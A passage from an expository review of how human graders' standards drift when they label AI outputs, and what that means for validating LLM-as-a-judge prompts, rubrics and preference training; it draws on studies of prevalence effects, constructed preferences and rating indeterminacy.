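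The same theory suggests that including some much worse replies could stop this. If the few remaining bad replies include some with a badness of 20, the reply is only 0.2 of the way along the range. Its judged badness falls to 0.46, so it passes again. Levari tested this in 2022 and found that extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect.

#### Replications and the opposite effect

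Other researchers have reproduced the basic result, but only under some conditions. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication that cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as in the 2018 study. When the program told them after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious. Rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback round first did not show the widening.

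*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more replications with colors. People's ratings of how similar the colors were also changed with the mix of colors, even when nobody asked them to name a category. That suggests perception can change along with the use of words, contrary to Stevens's objection.

Results are less consistent when the task has a clearer right answer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, neither group's judgments shifted much in either direction. Lyu and colleagues also review three studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. One found a shift like Levari's, one found a small shift and one found none. According to Albrecht and Spektor,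 judgments of body size shifted for women's bodies but not for men's, which is hard to explain if the effect depends only on frequency.

The opposite effect, where people miss more of the rare items, is better established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found across 62 results that larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts, and that feedback increased the shifts. Adding graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells in a block were cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more.

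Most people who grade AI outputs never find out whether a verdict was right, so they are more likely to show Levari's effect than its opposite. On labeling platforms that mix in items with known answers and tell workers how they did, the opposite effect is more likely. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on such a platform, where 20% of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback items were cancerous than when only 20% were.

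#### How well it fits the cases

The experts who sorted web pages saw the same 200 pages in both sessions, so examples becoming rarer within the task can't explain why their labels shifted. On Chatbot Arena, poor answers became rarer by any fixed standard. But the votes on unchanged pairs came from 398,059 network addresses, which averaged about three votes each, while Levari's participants judged hundreds of items. If rarity made the voters harsher, most of that change must have happened outside Chatbot Arena. EvalGen was designed to keep showing people outputs that were probably bad, so there is no reason to expect that bad outputs became rare as people graded.

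### Constructed preferences

In the explanations based on adaptation and rarity, a person starts with a standard, which then changes. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often don't have a preference until somebody asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

Their classic 1971 experiment used pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a very good chance of winning a small amount, and the other a smaller chance of winning much more. Students first chose between the two, and later said how much money each was worth to them. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. If the students had been reporting a fixed preference, both questions should have produced the same ranking. The usual explanation is that asking for a price draws attention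 to the size of the prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the result with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that it came from poor experimental methods, but found it again with real money at stake. This is strong evidence that the form of a question can change a preference, but it doesn't show that people have no stable preferences. Someone who has for years hated being asked twice for her order number will probably object to it however the question is worded.

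The theory predicts that graders' verdicts will depend on how the tool elicits them, and that standards will move most when people have no settled view. EvalGen's users seemed to have no settled view, since Shankar and colleagues heard five of the nine developers say things like "I guess" in a questioning tone as they graded. Four of those five added and reread criteria, compared with one of the other four. With only nine people, chance could easily produce that pattern.

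Of the three explanations, this one most readily allows for new criteria, because an output can bring to mind something that the prompt did not. But a criterion that seems new may also be something the person already cared about and had forgotten. For example, the business students choosing a school left out important objectives that they then recognized on a list.

It is unclear whether the scientists' stable weights count against the theory that preferences are constructed, because Zhang and colleagues asked each person how important the eight dimensions were before that person rated any ideas. A score based on those answers strongly predicted the overall rating. The scientists may have had firm priorities all along, or the survey may have led them to build their opinion from the same eight parts each time. The theory also doesn't easily explain why verdicts on Chatbot Arena kept getting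 harsher for 15 months while the four buttons stayed the same.

### An experiment to tell them apart

Chen and colleagues propose giving some people a stronger AI and others a weaker one. This experiment would show whether exposure matters but not why, because a stronger AI both raises average quality and makes bad answers rarer.

A better test would change one without the other. Suppose three groups grade 100 outputs that an outside panel has already scored for quality, half at 3 out of 10 and half at 7. Each group then grades another 100 with a different mix, and nobody gets feedback. Everyone grades the same anchor items, which score 4.5, before and after.

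| Second set of outputs | Average | Adaptation level predicts | Rarity of bad outputs predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 score 3, 50 score 7 | 5 | No change | No change |
| 50 score 3, 50 score 9 | 6 | Harsher | No change |
| 30 score 3, 40 score 5, 30 score 7 | 5 | No change | Harsher |

The third group matters most because its average and extremes stay the same while clearly bad outputs become rarer. Harsher verdicts there would support rarity over adaptation as the explanation. The second group is less decisive because its better outputs also extend the range, so range–frequency theory would predict harsher verdicts too.

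To test for constructed preferences, the researchers could show people pairs of anchor items, such as a dull but accurate reply and a charming one with a small mistake. People would choose the better reply in each pair and, at another time, score each reply separately. Random inconsistency would lead some people to choose the accurate reply but score the charming one higher, and about as many to do the reverse. If the contradictions mostly went one way, as they did with the gambles, the form of the question would be influencing people's judgments.

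## Whether there is a fixed set of correct labels

If a grader's answers can depend on the form of the question, and also change as she reads more outputs, it is hard to say which of them are correct. Shankar and colleagues asked whether there is a "ground truth" set of labels for researchers to elicit at all. There are four common answers. Some people think each item has a correct label and that changes are errors. Others trust later labels more, because the grader has seen more outputs by then. A third group thinks an item has no label until somebody judges it, and a fourth thinks a label is correct only relative to a written definition.

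### Changes as errors to average out

Most validation sets rely on the idea that each item has one correct label. If that holds and each grader mislabels a reply 10% of the time at random, the majority of three independent labels will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. But researchers rarely check whether a person gives the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported this check. None of the 56 considered that a person's inconsistency might be more than a quality problem.

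Some methods need labels that stay fixed. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a team collects human labels for a set of anchor items, keeps those labels fixed, and has an AI judge rescore the items over time. If the judge's scores move away from the labels, the judge must have changed. This works even if some labels are out of date, because they only need to stay the same. But it can't show whether the changed judge is better or worse by people's current standards.

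The idea of one correct label is most convincing when the right answer is clear. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* criticizes this idea but grants that it probably holds for many comparisons in which one response is clearly better.

Averaging repeated labels doesn't help when the grader's standard has changed. Suppose a developer labels an output "bad" twice while she wants all the entities to be proper nouns, then "good" once after she relaxes the rule to "most". The majority label is "bad". If she had relaxed the rule before the second label, the majority label for the same output would have been "good".

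The same critique also found, across two datasets, that leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, leaving them out should make little difference. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since fewer ratings per prompt remained, but average ratings also moved by 13.2 points out of 100.

Where the errors fall also matters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained models to predict people's preferences after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls changed a small model's preference in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners. This is an extreme case, because drift would hardly ever reverse every close call. But labels on borderline items are the most likely to change when a standard moves, and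 those changes mostly go in the same direction.

### Later labels as better labels

After grading a hundred replies, a grader knows which faults are common and has had time to notice ones she missed at first, so her later labels should be better informed. The best evidence is that the later labels from Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators were more useful than the earlier ones as examples for language models. However, the labels used for testing may have shared the later labels' conventions.

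But people also adapt to what they have just seen. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions in two blocks. After a block with few diseased lesions and feedback on each answer, people were more reluctant to call lesions diseased in the next block. Graders of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the result may not apply directly to them.

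Long experience doesn't guarantee better judgments. According to *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when the fakes are rare.

Suppose two people grade the same 200 replies in opposite orders. One finishes with a run of good replies and the other with a run of bad ones. If rarity makes people stricter, as in the experiment with blue dots, the first will label replies bad for mild faults that the second lets pass. Their later labels would then contradict each other even though both had seen the whole range of replies, so a label can't be correct just because it came later.

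A later label is better when the grader can point to something she overlooked the first time. If she can't, she could regrade the replies in a shuffled order once she has stopped changing her criteria, so that a run of good or bad replies influences her less. Shankar and colleagues argue, however, that criteria may never settle, in which case no label would be final.

### Verdicts that exist only in context

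If people form preferences when asked for them, there may be no earlier label for the grader to report. Wu tested how firmly people hold such preferences with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice was swapped for another. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked.

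Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This is strong evidence that people can give reasons for a choice they didn't make, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that matched their original choice. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. The head of support's note beside a label is useful,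 but it doesn't prove why she chose that label.

A reply that gives the wrong refund deadline is wrong whether or not the grader notices. This contradicts the view that verdicts exist only in context, which, taken literally, means that no grader can be mistaken. People are also more consistent than this view would suggest, since the crowd workers repeated most of their labels even on disputed items.

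*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* takes a more moderate position, with four kinds of response:

- A person may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Wildly different ratings of a routine greeting would be a sign of this.
- She may construct a preference on the spot. If she picks one answer in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference but still worth using.
- Her response may come from a flaw in the task, such as an unclear question.
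- She may have a genuine preference, which should last over time, survive a change of wording, and predict what she does.

Consistency alone doesn't show that people are judging the same thing. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative", and another as "emotionally supportive". Each could label the same outputs the same way every time and still disagree with the other, because nobody has told them which meaning to use.

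### Labels relative to a written definition

A written definition is meant to settle which labels are correct before anyone starts labeling. A label is then correct if it follows the definition, whatever the grader feels about the output. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can help write such definitions. They compared three definitions each for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. OpenAI's o3 model wrote one from a single prompt and another through a longer process with a literature review and simulated experts. The researchers adapted the third from published academic work.

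Each specification consists of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric describes a text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression toward it. The specification lists the possible groups and expressions and defines each one.

Two experts, one per concept, spent about 15 hours each assessing the results. All three specifications of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. The specifications of empathy scored 1, 2 and 4, and the one from a single prompt scored the 4. Some definitions were circular, such as race and ethnicity defined as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". Others had gaps. One pattern for claims that a group is inferior listed traits such as low intelligence and criminal nature but omitted physical inferiority.

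Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether different specifications of a concept draw the same distinctions. A language model labeled the same texts under each one, and the researchers tried to predict the labels under one specification from the labels under another:

recoverability = 1 − (remaining uncertainty / original uncertainty)

A score of 1 means one set of labels fully predicts the other, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for empathy. A team could therefore know a text's correct label under one specification and still know little about its label under another.

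Two models applying the same specification didn't fully agree either. Their average kappa was 0.52, below the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers asks of human experts.

These results don't show that definitions are useless, mainly because nobody tested whether people label better with a specification than without one. In addition, both experts were co-authors, an AI model wrote two of the three specifications of each concept, and the published work behind the third wasn't designed for this format. The models' disagreements may reflect their mistakes as well as unclear wording.

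Other work also suggests that making a task clearer does not eliminate differences in interpretation. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. After the researchers simplified the task, the evaluators still read the criteria differently and had their own thresholds for what was good enough.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a problem that lawyers already know. To reduce ambiguity, it proposes giving AI systems principles for interpreting rules, modeled on those that limit judges' discretion, and repeatedly rewriting the rules themselves. Both methods showed initial promise.

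But a rule can be unambiguous and still miss the concept. One definition in Agarwal and colleagues' study identified emotional support by searching for "here for you", "listen" or "understand". Everyone who applied this rule would get the same result, but it would count "I understand you want a refund, but the answer is no" as emotional support.

Writing the definition in advance therefore makes much of the problem a matter of wording, and people who write it before reading outputs will leave things out, as the dietitians and teachers did. It is still worth doing, because a grader who relaxes "all" to "most" without telling anyone produces labels that mix two standards, and nobody can tell where one ends. If she has to edit the definition to make that change, colleagues can object, and the team knows when the standard changed and which labels follow the old version.

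### Items with more than one defensible label

Even with a careful definition, several labels are reasonable for some items. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two causes. An item may be ambiguous because context is missing, or the concept may be vague because it is poorly defined. For example, the shop's bot might reply, "Refunds take 14 days. We can't speed this up." The head of support may think "polite" and "not polite" are both fair descriptions. She isn't being inconsistent or disagreeing with anyone, but she has to pick one label on the form.

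Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, showed that forcing one answer can change which AI judge looks best. They compare forced choice with a response set, in which the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply. Here is an invented example with 100 replies:

| Replies | Labels she finds reasonable | Her forced choice | Judge A's forced choice | Judge B's forced choice |
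|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Good | Good | 50 good | 50 good |
| 20 | Bad | Bad | 15 bad, 5 good | 20 bad |
| 30 | Good or bad | Good | 30 good | 10 good, 20 bad |

Judge A agrees with her on 95 replies and judge B on only 80, so she would choose A. But A makes five clear mistakes, while B makes none and disagrees with her only on debatable replies.

Now suppose she and both judges are asked to select every reasonable label. She and B select both labels for the 30 debatable replies, but A still selects only "good". B now matches her on all 100 replies and A on 65. If the shop wants a person to check every reply that could reasonably be called bad, B would find all 50 and A would find 15.

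She couldn't have worked this out from the forced choices, because different response sets can produce the same choices. Suppose 60% of raters call a reply good and 40% call it bad. Each rater may think only one label is reasonable, or 45% may accept only "good", 25% only "bad", and 30% both, splitting evenly when forced to choose. In the first case 40% of raters would accept "bad", and in the second 55% would. A shop that holds back replies when at least half of raters would accept "bad" should send the reply in the first case and hold it in the second.

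Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a task about toxic comments. But Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

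The exact figures depend on an assumption, because Guerdan and colleagues had real response sets from the judges but not from people. They estimated people's response sets by assuming a rate at which someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and repeated the analysis for a range of rates. The judges' own rates varied a lot, with estimates from 0.10 to 0.53 on one fluency task. People's rates may plausibly differ from the judges' too, but nobody has measured by how much on these tasks.

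The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If a team already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete response sets.

Response sets could also help a team recognize drift. If the head of support calls the reply about the 14-day wait polite in March and rude in April, her standard may not have changed, because she may have found both labels reasonable all along. But adopting her fourth criterion does change the response set, because "good" is no longer a reasonable label for reply two.

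### Old labels after three changes of mind

Suppose one grader relaxes "all" to "most" because the model rarely manages "all". Another notices a privacy leak that she missed earlier. A third rejects an answer she once accepted, because newer models do better. The four views lead to different treatment of the old labels:

| View | "All" becomes "most" | Missed privacy leak | Higher expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
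| Changes are errors | Average old and new | Average old and new | Average old and new |
| Later labels are better | Replace the old label | Replace the old label | Replace the old label |
| Verdicts exist only in context | Keep both | Keep both | Keep both |
| Labels follow a definition | Settle the wording, then relabel | Correct it if the definition covers leaks | Keep it unless the definition changes |

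Only someone who relies on a definition would treat the three cases differently, and even then the definition has to be a good one.

Whether the grader was right to relax her rule depends on what the entities are for. If a company publishes them as a list of brands, "sneakers" is an error however often the model makes it, so the old labels should stand and the later, more lenient ones need correcting. If somebody only skims the list to see what a tweet is about, one common noun does little harm, so the team should change the criterion to "most" and recheck the outputs that failed under "all". It helps to ask the grader whether she would still accept "most" from a model that nearly always managed "all". If she wouldn't, she has lowered her standard to suit the model rather than learned something about the task.

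The privacy leak is the easiest case. Suppose a grader passed a support reply because she didn't read far enough to see that it quoted an old email containing another customer's phone number. The number was there all along, so she should change the label to bad and search the other replies she passed for similar leaks. A majority vote wouldn't catch the mistake if two colleagues had overlooked the number too. If the written criteria don't mention private details, the old label is technically correct, but that is a reason to fix the criteria and then the label.

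When newer models have raised a grader's expectations, her old label may still accurately record what was acceptable at the time. Rising expectations may explain the harsher verdicts that Chen and colleagues found on nearly all the unchanged models. The team should keep the old label with its date and collect a new one for decisions about the current product. Overwriting the old label would make it look as if last year's bot had disappointed people who were satisfied with it.

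Sometimes, though, a newer model's answer reveals a real fault in the old one. If the new answer includes the 30-day limit on returns, the grader may realize that the old answer was missing something customers needed to know. She should then correct the old label, just as she would for the phone number.

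## What early labels can show about a judge prompt

After a team decides which old labels to keep, it still has a judge prompt that it tested before the grader changed her mind. If the labels are pass or fail, the team can easily calculate how far the judge's agreement with her current standard could be from the agreement it measured.

Suppose the judge disagrees with the early labels on a share e of the outputs, and the grader would now change a share d of those labels. There are only two possible labels, so if the judge disagreed with a label that has since changed, it agrees with the new one. If this is true of a share o of the outputs, then

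disagreement with current labels = e + d − 2o

The overlap, o, can range from zero to the smaller of e and d if e + d is at most 1. The judge's disagreement with current labels therefore lies between |e − d| and e + d. If the judge's mismatches are independent of which labels changed, o is about ed, and the disagreement is about e + d − 2ed.

In the refund example, e and d were both 0.1. The judge's only mismatch was on reply two, the only reply whose label changed, so the judge now matches the head of support's labels on all ten replies.

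A larger validation set is unlikely to give such a neat result. If a judge agrees with 90% of the early labels (e = 0.10), and we take d = 0.183 from the experts who sorted web pages twice, the judge's agreement with current labels lies between 71.7% and 91.7%. It is 75.4% if the judge's disagreements with the early labels are independent of the label changes. This value of d is only illustrative, because it comes from a different task in a 2014 study and includes random inconsistency as well as changes of mind.

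The figure for independence is near the bottom of the range because two fairly rare events seldom coincide by chance. Agreement is near the top if the judge applies the criteria more thoroughly than the grader did at first, as with reply two, and near the bottom if the judge misses the same faults she used to miss.

Tuning a prompt until it reproduces the early labels perfectly is of little use, because it would then reproduce the outdated ones too. Early labels can still help a team choose between two judges. Under independence, the disagreement also equals d + e(1 − 2d), so the judge that did better on the early labels still does better as long as d is below 0.5. With d = 0.183, a ten-point lead shrinks to about six points. Without independence, the order can reverse, because a judge with 95% early agreement could now agree 76.7% to 86.7% of the time, and one with 85% could agree 66.7%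 to 96.7% of the time.

To avoid using a figure from elsewhere, the grader can relabel 50 random outputs, and the team can compare the new labels with the judge's verdicts. If 40 match, the 95% confidence interval for current agreement is about 67% to 89%. This interval is no narrower than the range above, but it comes from the team's own task and shrinks with more labels.

### A stricter standard and an unchanged judge

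Agreement also hides which kind of mistake has become more common. Suppose a grader fails 30 of 100 outputs. The judge catches 27 of them and wrongly fails seven good ones, so it agrees with her on 90. She then adds a requirement, and 15 outputs that she had passed now fail. The effect depends on whether the judge had passed them too:

| | Early labels | Now, if the judge passed all 15 | Now, if the judge had failed 7 of the 15 |
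|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that fail | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Failures the judge catches | 27 (90%) | 27 (60%) | 34 (76%) |
| False alarms | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 75% | 89% |

If the judge passed all 15, agreement drops by 15 points and the share of failures it catches drops by 30 points. Cohen's kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.48. The judge's verdicts have not changed, and a report based on the early labels would still show that it catches nine failures in ten.

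### Labels made under two standards

Many validation sets contain labels from both before and after a change. That limits the agreement of any consistent judge, meaning one that gives the same verdict to the same kind of output whenever the grader labeled it. If the old and new standards differ on a share s of outputs, and a share f of the labels follow the old one, the highest agreement such a judge can expect is

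1 − s × (the smaller of f and 1 − f)

This assumes that the outputs in the two batches are similar. For example, suppose a grader labels 120 outputs under her old standard and 80 under her new one, and the two standards differ on 15% of outputs. A judge that always follows the old standard disagrees with 12 of the later labels and scores 94%, the highest score a judge could be expected to reach. One that always follows the new standard disagrees with 18 of the early labels and scores 91%, so a team that picks the higher score would choose the outdated judge.

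Automatic tuning would make the same choice. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoCalibrate, in which GPT-4 drafts scoring criteria from expert-labeled examples. The method keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' labels, then shows GPT-4 the worst disagreements so it can revise the drafts. On one set of news summaries, this raised the average correlation with experts from 0.578 to 0.638. But with the mixed labels above, a draft that followed the new standard would appear to make 18 mistakes, and GPT-4 would try to correct them. Liu and colleagues point out that people can edit the criteria if their preferences change, since the criteria are in plain language.

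### Whether rewriting the criterion changes the verdicts

Editing the criteria helps only if the judge follows the new wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for medical answers and checking whether the verdicts reversed too. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The judge, another small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded answers from Gemma-7b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1,000 health conversations.

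| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violates" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfies" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge often fails to follow a change in the criterion, but the low reversal rates probably exaggerate the problem. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violates", and an answer can violate both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct starting dose" and "gives an incorrect starting dose".

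A second test gives stronger evidence against the judge. The criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. In 37.7% of 493 pairs, the judge decided that only the answer written to satisfy the criterion did so. In 17.8%, it chose only the answer written to violate it. Coin tosses would give 25% for each. Some of the answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but this judge was clearly unreliable.

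Rewriting a rubric can greatly change the grades newer judges give. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. The judges passed at least 96% of the correct reports when a person wrote the checks but almost none when a model wrote them, mainly because the model's checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weakness. Changing the judge changed the results by only a few points. All three judges are Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

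Broader rubrics may have less effect than separate yes-or-no checks. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), judges including GPT-5.2 Pro graded university-level mathematical proofs under two rubrics, and the average scores were very similar. The paper concludes that the judges relied mostly on their own idea of a good proof, although the averages would also be similar if the two rubrics agreed about most proofs. Details unrelated to the standard can also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of score levels but kept their definitions, and the change affected every judge to some degree. A team that rewrites a criterion should therefore keep the numbering the same.

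The head of support can check her fourth criterion by running the judge on reply seven with and without the repeated question. If the verdict is the same both times, adding the criterion has not fixed the judge.

### Reading outputs first and keeping versions

A team can have fewer outdated labels if it reads some outputs before writing the criteria. This catches common faults but can miss rare ones, and Shankar and colleagues saw people who graded first refine their criteria again later. To avoid tying the criteria to the quirks of the sample, the team can write a draft before reading, as Szymanski and her co-authors recommend, and mark what it adds afterward. The evidence for either order comes from watching people write criteria, not from comparing the resulting judges.

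Recording a date and a criteria version with each label lets a team separate the 120 early labels from the 80 later ones, though it doesn't make the labels more accurate. The team should also record who or what wrote each criterion. Asgari and colleagues started with model-written checks that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. After Claude Opus revised the checks using 36 reports labeled pass or fail, the checks passed more than 80%. The revision also added a check for any other real weakness a report had left out.

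The researchers then asked Opus to review the checks for gaps and ambiguity without giving it any labels. Over four rounds, it deleted the new check for nearly every system, in one case calling it vague. The share of reports that failed for omitting a weakness nobody had anticipated fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. So criteria can drift even when no person changes their mind.

Locking the checks that came from people or labels protected this check, but some overly strict new checks still got in. Results improved when Asgari and colleagues also tested each change against labeled reports. With both safeguards, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality.

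### Regrading without the judge's verdict

After the criteria change, the grader can regrade the early outputs. She should do this without seeing the judge's verdicts, because people tend to adopt AI labels they can see.

The best evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines, with five people per quote. Some saw GPT-4's suggested tags and others saw none. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority tags of workers who saw no suggestions, while the same GPT-4 tags scored 0.79 against the tags of workers who saw them.

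Some of that increase may reflect better labels, since there were 20 possible tags and a suggestion could remind people of one they had missed. The task was also subjective, and experts might rely less on suggestions. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, people who have seen a judge's answers can't independently check that judge.

Reviewers also miss clear errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that the researchers had prepared and presented as an AI's work. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's definitions. People with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many errors people would have made without them. But it does suggest that reviewers are least reliable when a verdict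 depends on a written rule, as most of an AI judge's verdicts do.

Agreement with an AI judge can also look higher if a team asks graders whether the judge's score is acceptable instead of asking for their own scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders scored AI answers to business cases before seeing an AI judge's score. The human and AI scores were within ten percentage points in 40% of assignments. When the graders then saw the judge's score, they rated it acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of judgments. They may not have changed their minds, because they could find a score acceptable even if they would have given a different one.

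Once the grader has recorded her new label, the judge's verdict can help her find mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what texts reveal about their writers, showed annotators the model's answers only after they gave their own. An expert then reviewed examples chosen mainly for disagreement. In several cases the model found something people had missed, such as an Italian comment that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

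However, reviewing only disagreements makes the judge look better than it is. When there are only two possible labels, any label the grader changes in such a review will then match the judge's. In the stricter-standard example, the judge and the grader had both passed all 15 outputs with outdated labels, so reviewing their ten disagreements would find none of the 15 and leave agreement at 90% or higher. If the grader also relabeled 20 randomly chosen outputs from the 90 on which they agreed, she would find about three outdated labels on average and would have less than a 2% chance of missing all 15.

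Her old labels should also be hidden when she regrades. In the EvalGen study, participant P8 gave bad grades just to match earlier ones, and visible labels encourage the same habit.

### Relabeling only the affected outputs

If the grader has only added a requirement, her 30 early fails still stand and she only needs to reread the 70 passes. She may be able to reread even fewer if she knows exactly what changed. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* gives the example of a rule that flags payments above 5,000. If the limit drops to 3,000, only payments between the two amounts can change label.

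In tests on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, the paper's updating method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records. Updating the labels and the model took an average of 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabeling everything and retraining. The updated models were 92.3% accurate.

These savings depend on rules that a program can apply to structured data. A program can find every payment between 3,000 and 5,000, but it can't reliably find every "slightly rude" reply. For criteria like that, a team could run the judge with the old and new wording and relabel the outputs whose verdict changes. This would work only if the judge follows the new wording, so the team should also relabel a random sample of the remaining outputs.

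### Anchor items and fresh labels

Anchor items can show that a standard has moved even when nobody announced a change. Repeated research ideas served as anchors for scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and frozen models served as anchors for votes on Chatbot Arena. Pass/fail labels need quite a few anchors because each label can only change or stay the same. The symmetry test needs at least six changes in one direction to detect a shift. If a stricter standard changes 15% of labels, 40 anchors would produce six changes on average, but fewer than six over 40% of the time.

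The same items can help when a supplier replaces the model behind the judge. Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed set with the new judge before using it for anything important. If the scores have only shifted up or down together, the team can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the team should rescore the old outputs. If the new judge can no longer tell outputs apart, the team should withhold the scores. People should also regrade the anchors, because the judge's scores can't show whether the human standard has moved.

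Fresh labels show whether the judge matches people now. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people label about 300 new AI-written explanations each week. The team compares the judge with the majority label and accepts a lower score if individual raters also agree less with the majority that week. The judge stayed within the accepted range throughout a large online test. Accepting a lower score is fair when the explanations are harder to judge, but it could hide the start of a real change in the raters' standards. If only one of three raters has adopted a new standard, the raters disagree more and the check on the judge becomes more lenient.

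Teams can also use fresh labels to update the judge prompt regularly. Kleinkop and colleagues scheduled up to six updates in each of their tests on shopping conversations, and the updates could restore agreement after the mix of cases changed. No updating method or schedule worked best in every test. Their default setup used the newest labels to write a new prompt and the previous batch to test it. That made sense if the graders' standard stayed fixed, but if they had changed their minds, the older labels could lead the program to reject a prompt that correctly applied the new standard.

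### A test set graded last

The most direct solution is to settle the criteria and the judge prompt first, then have the grader label a new random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Her standard has had no time to change since she labeled them, so d is zero apart from random slips and any drift during the session. If she adds a criterion while grading, she should regrade the sample, and the team should revise the judge prompt and then draw a new sample for the final test.

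A revision can pass an old validation set and still do damage on cases the set doesn't cover. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, a revision of the checks changed no verdicts on the labeled reports that the researchers used to approve revisions. On reports about other systems, it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

The final sample also needs enough failures. If it contains 30 failures and the judge catches 27, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 74% to 97%. With only ten failures, the interval would be much wider.

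### Labels used for training

When a team trains a model by rewarding the outputs that a judge passes, an outdated standard affects the model as well as the report. In the stricter-standard example, the judge passes 66 outputs, only three of which were bad by the early labels. If those 66 include all 15 outputs whose labels changed from pass to fail, 18 are bad by the new labels, and more than a quarter of the rewards would go to outputs that the grader now rejects.

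Other methods train directly on people's choices between two responses, without a judge. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted it to give older choices less weight:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

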